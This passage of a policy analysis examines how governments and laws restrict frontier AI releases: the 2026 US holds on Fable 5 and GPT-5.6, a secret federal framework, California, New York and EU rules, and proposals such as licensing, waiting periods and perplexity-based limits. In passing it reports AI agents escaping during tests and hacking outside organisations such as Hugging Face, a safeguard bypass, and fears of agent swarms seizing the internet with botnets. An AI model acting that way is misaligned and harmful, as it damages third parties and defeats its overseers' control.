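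The preview went to roughly 20 partners, and the government reportedly approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said only, in its notice, that it had told the government about the partners' participation. That leaves unclear whether OpenAI chose the customers itself and gave the government a list, or whether officials could reject names and so shared in the decision. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) supports the second reading, since it describes the partners as vetted by the federal government.

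OpenAI said this should not become the default way to launch a model. Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers". Testing can produce evidence about a model, but a government that picks the first customers also decides which companies get a commercial advantage.

On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available the next day. The restriction had lasted 13 days. The government does not appear to have published any test result that led it to request the restriction or to lift it.

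The launch was much like the process in the June order, with the government getting access first, then trusted partners, then the public. But the agencies had until 1 August to finish the framework, so OpenAI had no finished rules to consult when it launched the model.

### What became of the framework?

The administration met the August deadline but published nothing. An official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final and that the White House would discuss it with companies the next day (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

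On 1 September, Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against abuses of government power, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It had asked for the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of participating companies, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, almost all of them blacked out. Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) reports that the pages revealed almost nothing apart from the names of two officials involved.

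The framework was still unpublished on 13 October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed basic facts that were still unknown, such as which models the framework covers and whether a participating company may still share its model with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK AI Security Institute because it tests unreleased models.

It is unclear which models have gone through the framework since August, or whether it has delayed any of them. In September, for example, the US government was among the first to test the full cyber abilities of OpenAI's Astra, but that doesn't show whether OpenAI was using the framework.

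Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies had read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer can ask the government whether its model is covered, but it cannot plan a launch around rules it hasn't seen. Leaving out developers who publish weights is especially odd, because the government could not reverse their releases with a later directive.

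### Were these sound decisions?

A company that has to hold back a model needs to know the criteria, evidence and reasons for the hold, and what would end it. It also needs somewhere to appeal. Neither of the June restrictions met these needs well.

| Requirement | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Known criteria | None published | None published |
| Evidence | A report of one bypass, whose importance Anthropic disputed | No test result made public |
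| Reasons | National security in general terms, with more detail given verbally | A request, with no detailed public explanation |
| Exit criterion | None announced in advance; controls ended after a new classifier and several promises | None announced in advance; the limit ended with the government's agreement |
| Right of appeal | Limited at best | No formal decision to appeal against |

Anthropic's options for appealing the Fable 5 restriction depended on which law the government used. If it relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the usual basis for Commerce Department controls, Anthropic had few options, because the act exempts decisions under it from the general law on judicial review of agencies. A company can still bring a constitutional claim, but that takes longer than the 18 days the restriction lasted. OpenAI could legally have refused the government's request, but the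 Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued that the directive against Anthropic two weeks earlier served as an implicit threat to any company that refused.

#### The case for acting quickly

The government had a serious risk to consider. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) described models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex cyber operations with little human help. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. When a credible company then reports a way around the safeguards on a more powerful public model, officials can't reasonably wait for a perfect test.

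The reasoning behind safety margins supports suspending a model quickly, since even a small chance of severe harm can outweigh the losses from suspending a safe model. The government can also reverse a mistaken suspension, unlike an attack on a hospital or a power grid.

The same reasoning limits how long the suspension should last. The chance of danger falls as tests come back clean, while the harm from the suspension grows each day that defenders go without the model. The first weekend without Fable 5 is therefore easier to justify than the third week. Some of the delay may have been necessary to train and check the new classifier, but the government did not publish a condition that would let outsiders judge this.

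There are also reasons to keep the government's hacking benchmark secret. If it were public, developers could train models to score just below the threshold, and hostile states would learn which abilities worried American officials. According to TechRadar, the White House argued that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that even unclassified material need not go to everyone.

#### The case against case-by-case decisions

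Critics from different political camps concluded that the voluntary system was in practice a licensing system. On the day of GPT-5.6's limited launch, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had set up involuntary preapproval and that the two restrictions proved it. The Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion but accepted that the action against Anthropic "may have been legitimate" and that another administration might have done the same.

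The licensing label fits GPT-5.6 better than Fable 5, because OpenAI in practice waited for permission before its general launch. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after the government had helped test its safeguards, and access was cut off three days later. That was closer to a product recall, which is harder for customers to plan for than a licensing delay. Two cases in one month don't establish a permanent system, and secrecy makes it hard to tell whether the practice has continued.

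The critics' worry about favouritism applies whichever label is used. The Defense Department had earlier named Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic had sued. When the order came out, Juan Londoño, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, warned that a government role in choosing partners could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Nobody has shown that the order was retaliation, and the restriction on OpenAI, which had a Defense Department contract, is some evidence that it wasn't. But Anthropic received an order while OpenAI received a request. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell whether this was because the models differed, because one was already on sale, or because of the companies' relations with the government.

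In November, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISI, which had been renamed by then, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. This could make CAISI's findings less independent of the people deciding on a model's release.

The government can publish its review procedure while keeping the tests secret. Tech Policy Press suggested that it could classify its detailed benchmarks and publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models are under review. The government could also publish the maximum length of each stage, the official who decides, and the body that hears appeals. None of these details would help a developer cheat on the benchmarks. If the government had published them before June, Anthropic would have known how long a suspension could last without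 new evidence, and OpenAI would have known who could end its preview.

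## Which laws and agreements can stop a release?

When the US government wanted Fable 5 withdrawn, it used export controls because Congress had passed no law on releasing AI models. Some American states and the European Union have laws for frontier models, and the largest American developers have signed a voluntary accord. These laws and the accord differ most in what happens when a developer doesn't comply. As of early December 2026, no regulator appears to have used any of these laws or the accord to stop a frontier model.

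| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What follows if a developer falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Mainly disclosure |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | An auditor's finding |
| California's SB 813 | A bill, apparently not law | Loss of a certificate and of a defence in court |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | A fine of up to $1 million per violation |
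| New York's RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, signed by most large Western developers | The developer must not go ahead, by its own judgement |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | A fine, or a request to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |
| EU ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent | In force since 2 December 2026 | A bar on sale and use, with larger fines |

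### The American state laws

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. These developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use.

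The law therefore requires a decision procedure but leaves the decision to the company. A company takes on more legal risk by making firm promises than by making vague ones. If its framework promises a hold after a failed test and the company releases the model anyway, the attorney general can seek a fine. If the framework says only that the company "may consider" a hold, the release doesn't violate it. The company can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

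Companies can limit that risk by writing a separate document for the regulator. thezvi pointed out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own policy, and feared that companies would submit one framework for the law and keep another "for real". SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protects employees who report them, so a company can't safely ignore the framework it publishes, though it can still publish a weak one.

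New York came closer to barring releases. In June 2025 its legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and the amended law no longer contains this prohibition. It closely follows California's SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline for reporting safety incidents (72 hours rather than 15 days) and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

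The removed clause was weaker than it sounds, because the developer would have been the first to judge whether a risk was unreasonable, and the attorney general would probably have learned of a bad judgement only after the launch. But it would have applied regardless of what the company had written in its own policy, and neither state's law now has a clause like that.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei grouped Illinois's SB 315 with the California and New York laws as transparency legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had supported such legislation because nobody knew enough about the risks in 2024 and 2025 to write more precise rules.

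California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general license private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. A developer that failed certification could still have released its model, but without that defence. The defence would have encouraged certification only if developers feared being sued, and it could also have shielded a company whose certifier had been careless. In his November essay, Amodei argued that complying with AI rules should not protect a company from liability.

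#### How much does a fine deter?

Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year and would lose $150 million by delaying a launch for six weeks. A $1 million fine, about 26 minutes of revenue, would hardly affect its decision. The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, which for this developer would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue. That fine would persuade a company that cared only about money to delay if it thought the chance of paying the maximum was above 25 percent.

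In September, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A $250,000 fine would be less than half a percent of the same developer's daily revenue. Fines this small can influence a developer only through publicity or by making it easier for injured people to sue.

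### The EU Code's rule for going ahead

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

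The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these duties into a procedure. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to:

1. identify the systemic risks, which always include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation
2. define measurable risk tiers for each, including at least one tier that the model has not reached
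3. test the model and estimate the risk, with a safety margin for what the tests may have missed
4. determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable
5. go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it is.

If the risk is unacceptable, or the company can foresee that it soon will be, the company must act before it continues. It can add safeguards and repeat the assessment, restrict access, keep the model off the market, or withdraw it. The rule covers development as well as release. A company needs a finding that the risk is acceptable to proceed, so in principle it should stop if the assessment is missing.

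The Code's weakness is that the company judges whether its model's risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote. Heron was over its developer's threshold and had a broken classifier, so under the Code the developer would have to hold it. If the developer had set the threshold at 18 networks instead of 12, it could have called the risk acceptable. The Commission could object that such a threshold doesn't satisfy Article 55, but it would first have to learn of it. Signatories send the Commission a report on each model around the time of its launch, sometimes up to 15 business days later, and don't have to wait for approval.

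Signing the Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined in 2025. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show the Commission that it has another adequate way of doing so.

### What a harmonised standard adds

A harmonised standard is one that the European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to it in its Official Journal, authorities must presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show why. A company may ignore the standard, but it must then prove compliance another way, which usually costs more.

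The legal consequences of failing to meet a standard come from the law behind it. The EU AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices, to complete a conformity assessment before selling them. Frontier models face no such check before sale. Until a harmonised standard for these models exists, providers can follow the Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act, but this does not create the legal presumption of compliance that following a harmonised standard would.

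Late standards can also delay a law. The high-risk rules should have begun to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, partly because the harmonised standards were late, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The delay let companies go on selling high-risk systems without the assessment, whereas a missing document led to a hold for Heron. The new dates are fixed and no longer depend on when the standards appear.

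### What the Commission can do, and what it has done

The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) describes its powers to evaluate models, restrict access and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission can open a structured dialogue with the provider and make any commitments the provider offers there legally binding. A company can challenge a fine in the EU's courts. This procedure doesn't require approval before a launch, so the Commission's power is closer to ordering a product recall than to refusing a licence.

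So far the Commission has only asked questions. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mills reported that more than 30 companies got theirs on 1 September. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions on Article 55. By mid-October the Commission's AI Office had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their agents hacked outside organisations. The Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relayed a Euronews report.

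On 6 November the Office asked the two companies further questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that both had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

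In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Nobody has reported a fine, a restriction or a withdrawal under these rules.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a company puts a model on the market, but Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development. An agent's escape during a test could therefore be exempt under Article 2, or it could be evidence that the provider assessed its risks badly under Article 55. The exemption is easier to invoke if the company had never sold the model. If the exemption applies, European law would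 do little about the kind of event that led to most of OpenAI's training pauses.

Some campaigners want the Commission to use stronger powers. An open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) called for the full sequence of powers, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. It also asked the EU to build the capacity to check companies' declarations about themselves, since the most demanding duties depend on those declarations.

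#### A European ban that depends on safeguards

One part of the AI Act makes the right to sell a system depend directly on how good its safeguards are. Since 2 December, companies may not sell an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the ban covers systems intended to make such material, as well as systems where the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and there are no "reasonable and adequate" measures that reliably prevent it.

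A general image generator falls under the second test. Its provider can sell it only with good filters and could not easily rely on contract terms alone. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, more than twice the percentage for breaches of the systemic-risk rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

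The same wording would be harder to apply to biological weapons. An inspector can easily test an image generator, and repeat the test, by asking for forbidden pictures and looking at the results, but nobody can safely check whether a model's weapons advice works. Even for images, "adequate" is vague, and the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January. But the ban shows that lawmakers can prohibit a release without first settling every detail of the test.

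### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his company's use of embedded evaluators.

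None of those steps obliges a company to hold back a model. If an auditor reported that a safeguard had failed, the board committee could still approve the launch. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", is also voluntary and legally unenforceable, so even a promise to hold back a model would depend on the company's goodwill.

A bad audit could still matter indirectly. Directors who have read it can't later claim ignorance, and a listed company that tells investors it follows the accord takes a legal risk if it doesn't. These pressures are weak if only the board sees the audit, because they depend on it reaching someone who can sue.

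### Proposals for a power to block

In June, Amodei proposed treating frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Models above a threshold of computing power would need testing by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed unacceptable risk. The tester could be an agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects.

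According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, his November proposal would require companies to assess alignment, monitoring and security each time they start training a frontier model or using one internally, and would let regulators block either step as well as release. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds that a company could not pass without matching progress on safety, but the essay proposes no values for them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, called the combination "something close to a license to train", because an agency could stop a training run even if no disaster was imminent.

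Extending the power to training makes sense if the danger begins before release, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. It also makes the regulator's task harder, because there is no finished model to test before training. The agency would have only plans, forecasts and results from smaller models, so it would mostly be judging the company's security and its ability to stop a training run.

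Sexton wanted a simpler rule, under which every frontier model would get an independent review before launch and a model that failed would stay off the market. Decisions to block would have time limits, and defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. He found that the main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, doesn't require anyone to decide before launch whether a model is safe enough. Under the bill, a licensed private auditor who finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model, even during development.

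The FRONTIER Act allows a model to be released unless someone raises an alarm, whereas Sexton's rule holds it until someone clears it. An emergency power suits a danger that an auditor can recognise in time. If the evidence is merely missing, only a mandatory review would delay the release, because there is no alarm to raise.

A mandatory review also reduces the competitive disadvantage of being cautious. Under disclosure laws, a developer can publish everything required and still release a model that its own safety team thinks is dangerous. If it holds the model back, it loses customers to competitors. A mandatory review would impose the same wait on every company the law covers.

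### How a legal waiting period could work

Amodei also wants a law to limit how quickly AI can help build its successors. A company that trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to advance the next frontier models, though it could use the model for safety work during that time. A qualified agency could extend the wait. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) reports that he compared this to a "control rod" in a reactor. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a shorter, voluntary version of this delay.

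annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, worked out a stricter design. Each time a developer wants to use a saved copy of a model, it first files the copy's hash with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the exact weights, and changing the weights changes the hash. The developer may then use that copy only for safety testing until a set number of days has passed, perhaps 10 at first and up to 90 later. The developer may keep training the model in the meantime.

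With a 60-day wait, a copy filed on 1 March becomes available on 30 April. If training continues and the developer files an improved copy on 15 March, that one becomes available on 14 May. A developer that files a copy every two weeks would, after the first two months, have a new one to use every two weeks. The law would delay the use of each copy by 60 days, but research would never have to stop completely.

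The filing date removes one ambiguity in Anthropic's wait, which is whether staff may use copies saved before the end of training. Other parts of the design deal with evasion and emergencies:

- A whole family of models comes under the rule once any copy is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait.
- A developer that wrongly claims a model isn't covered pays a penalty.
- The auditor can release one named copy early to deal with a specific incident, such as a harmful model that is already causing damage, and a public body then confirms or revokes the decision.

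The design does not block developers from training later copies. annawang thought blocking this would encourage them to save fewer copies for testing, and would let better algorithms build up, leading to a sudden jump when the wait ended.

Amodei's version restricts only research on future frontier models, so staff could use a new model for other work straight away. That burdens the company less, but someone has to decide whether each project counts as capabilities research. annawang's version bans nearly all internal use, which burdens the company more, but an auditor could check compliance from access records. Both versions need a way to measure "much more capable", and developers would have a reason to keep each improvement just below the threshold.

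A hash proves which copy of a model a company tested, but it can't prove that the copy went unused, so the auditor also needs reliable records from inside the company. A law that allows extensions should specify what finding justifies one. Otherwise the agency could let every wait expire after 60 days or renew it indefinitely, and nobody could show that its decision was wrong.

### Objections to a power to block

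#### The state may lack the people

About two and a half people spent eleven weeks on METR's study of research at Anthropic. A regulator that spent as much effort on each of four risks for 20 models a year would need about 48 full-time specialists. At $500,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $24 million, more than CAISI's budget. The true figure is probably higher, because METR did not test the unreleased models.

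That is a small sum for a government. The main obstacle is hiring, because the people needed are scarce and AI companies pay them well. Licensed private auditors could hire more flexibly, but they would have a conflict of interest if the developers paid them. The power to block a release also doesn't make the required risk reports more reliable, and thezvi thought a company could probably game one if it wanted to.

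#### Large companies may benefit

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued that rules only firms with "armies of lawyers" can afford would let incumbents write the rules and keep others out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Amodei's proposal covers only frontier companies, so most start-ups would never deal with the regulator. The objection is stronger for a company trying to reach the frontier. If a review costs $20 million, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer with $20 billion and 20 percent for a challenger with $100 million. Public funding for a challenger's first review would reduce this barrier, but it would not stop large companies from influencing the standards, because they have most of the experts and data. Amodei runs one of those companies, which is a reason to examine his proposals closely but not evidence that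 they are wrong.

#### Officials may misuse the power

Le Pogam also called the regulator the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei wrote at length about aligning AI but not about the officials who would have the power to block a release. The June restrictions make this a practical concern.

In his June essay, Amodei proposes limiting the power to the four named risks and requiring safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In his November essay, he asks for a defined administrative process. Sexton replied that the White House already has a veto in practice, so the choice is between a power with rules and one without. This answer is good but incomplete. A new law would leave the export powers in place unless Congress also limited them, and a president who disliked the regulator's decision could use them again. The protections would also depend on courts acting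 within weeks, since a company that wins its appeal a year later has already missed its planned launch.

#### Reviews may be too slow

Developers release new models every few months, but Sexton acknowledged that agencies such as the FDA can take years to reach a decision. A deadline would help, but someone has to decide what happens if the regulator misses it. Automatic release would reward companies for swamping reviewers with material, while a continued hold would let an understaffed agency block a model by doing nothing. A workable compromise is to begin the review during training and let the regulator extend a hold for short periods only if it publishes its reasons and names the missing evidence.

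#### The proposals may be too weak

Some critics think a power to block individual models is not enough. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* cited safety experts who believed Amodei's plan would not stop the most dangerous advances. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

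The positions are closer in law, because an agency that can block training above a capability threshold could set the threshold below superintelligence and keep it there permanently. The positions differ on who should make that choice. Casar and Sanders want Congress to make it now, while Amodei would leave it to an agency, which can respond to new evidence but which companies can also lobby.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Parekh reported that Senate Democrats were preparing a comprehensive AI bill for the session that begins in January. President Trump would still have to sign it, or Congress would have to override his veto. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum and let states go further in most areas, so a state could restore the clause that New York dropped and would not have to wait for Congress to act.

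## Can a delay hold if competitors do not wait?

A developer that delays a model loses income immediately, while everyone shares the benefit. It usually has to choose without knowing whether its competitors will wait too. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading laboratories signed a statement, apparently the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. They also called for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development, according to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*.

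### A game with two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have a model that falls short of the same safety standard. Each decides whether to hold or release its model without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs in the table are invented, with A's listed first and B's second.

| | B holds | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds its model, developer A gets a payoff of 4 by releasing and 3 by holding. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and 0 by holding. A does better by releasing in both cases, and so does B. They therefore both release and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held. A mutual promise to hold doesn't help, because each gains by breaking it.

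A penalty can change the outcome. Releasing is worth exactly 1 more than holding, whatever the other developer does, so a developer that expects to lose more than 1 by releasing below the standard will hold. The expected penalty is the chance of detection multiplied by the fine:

chance of detection × fine > 1

If the chance of detection is 25 percent, the fine has to be above 4 points. If it is 80 percent, a fine above 1.25 points is enough. If one point is worth $150 million, the cost of a six-week delay in the earlier example, these fines are $600 million and $187.5 million. Better inspection can therefore make up for a low legal limit on fines, but California's maximum of $1 million per violation would be far too small in this example even if the state caught every violation.

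The penalty also has to apply to both developers. If only A faces it, A holds and gets 0, while B releases and gets 4. A national law could put that country's developers in A's position.

### What the payoffs leave out

OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic have all announced delays that no law required, although the game predicts that no developer will wait alone. In OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Outsiders can't check how much the pause hurt OpenAI's competitive position, but developers evidently have reasons to wait that the table omits.

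One is reputation. Amodei wrote that many recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says something similar sometimes happens with customers. If a good reputation were worth more than 1 point, a developer would hold without any fine. But his evidence comes from his own company's hiring, and a practice that attracts recruits may require a much smaller sacrifice than a long delay.

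Developers also meet the same competitors again with every new model. Suppose each holds as long as the other does, but always releases once the other has broken the arrangement. A developer that breaks it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round, because it gets 1 instead of 3. If δ is the chance that another round follows, holding pays when

2δ / (1 − δ) > 1, or δ > 1/3

This works only if each developer can see what the other did. A company can see a competitor's public releases, but not its internal use of a model. The arrangement also fails if a developer expects its next model to speed up its research so much that competitors never catch up, because that developer then has little to fear from later rounds.

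The risk of an accident can make an early release less attractive. If releasing early adds a 10 percent chance of an accident in which the developer would lose 15 points, the expected loss is 1.5 points, and holding is better. An accident can also bring restrictions and distrust on the whole industry, but a developer that counts only its own losses will ignore the harm to others. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) urged every frontier company to act as if the attack on Hugging Face had happened to it. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

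Finally, the table assumes that each developer knows what the other is doing. In practice, two companies may both release early because each wrongly believes the other is about to. Altman and Brockman complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". More openness would correct these false fears, but it could also confirm that a competitor is close behind.

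### Clauses that depend on competitors

Some companies' policies account for competitors that do not wait. Under Anthropic's policy, a delay has depended largely on whether the company has a significant lead since February 2026. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

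Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace, and the careful ones lose influence and the frontier models they need for safety research. OpenAI's clause rests on a slightly different argument, that withholding a model protects few people if the same dangerous help is already available elsewhere.

Critics reply that a company with such a clause helps create the race it uses as an excuse. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argued that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can influence others, which leads them to race as well. OpenAI's clause is also hard to reconcile with Altman's own statement, reported by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do.

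The critics have the stronger argument about Anthropic's condition. If two developers are level, neither has a significant lead, so neither has to delay, and they end up in the worst shared outcome in the table. The condition binds only a company that is well ahead, and that company can wait most easily. OpenAI's clause is narrower because it applies only after a competitor has released something. Outsiders would also learn that OpenAI had used the clause.

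The argument that a second dangerous model adds little risk is also incomplete. Suppose one model's safeguards stop 90 percent of determined attackers. If a second model's safeguards are equally effective, and the chances of getting past each are independent, an attacker who tries both models succeeds 19 percent of the time instead of 10 percent. The second model would add almost no risk only if the first had no working safeguards or if the same attacks worked on both.

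Anthropic's public calls for a slower industry don't commit it to slowing down. As thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company states in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

### A common limit based on perplexity

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a 22 November 2026 essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, proposes that all frontier developers agree not to train beyond a certain level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limit would be based on perplexity, along with other measurements.

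Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability. The log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next, averaged over the whole text. If a model gives two correct tokens probabilities of 50 and 25 percent, the log-perplexity is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2 = 1.04. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.83, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens.

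Lower scores are better. OpenAI measured its published scores on a fixed portion of its internal code (Exame, 2026). The last two columns of the table follow from the scores, assuming natural logarithms.

| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Recent OpenAI models | Below 0.80 | Below 2.23 | Above 45% |
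| Model that began to produce major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50% to 51% |

Small changes in the score have come with large changes in what the models can do. OpenAI had given its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before many results came quickly, at a score of about 0.76. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in pretraining research as soon as 2027, and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

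A perplexity limit would have an advantage over a limit on computing power. More efficient training methods can produce a stronger model with the same number of operations, but the improvement still shows up in the perplexity score. Developers can also measure the score during pretraining, before they turn the model into a product.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses:

- Developers use different test data and training data, so their scores are hard to compare.
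- Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses advances made after pretraining, such as training a model to reason step by step.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some text is inherently unpredictable. Near that floor, a small drop in the score could mean a large jump in ability.

The omission of later training is the most serious problem. thezvi noted that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from reasoning and other training after the first stage. If developers had agreed in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's level of perplexity, they could still have built far more capable models with little or no breach.

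The scores may also be less exact than they look. OpenAI acknowledges it had little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is partly a measurement artefact. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Google DeepMind researchers say a low score does not prove accuracy.

The biggest gap in Pachocki's proposal is that he gives no number or start date for the first limit, as Rosario (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast, not a proposed ceiling. He is a little clearer about the exit criterion. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a monitor reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. But he does not say how often a new monitor would have to catch misconduct.

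### Limits relative to people

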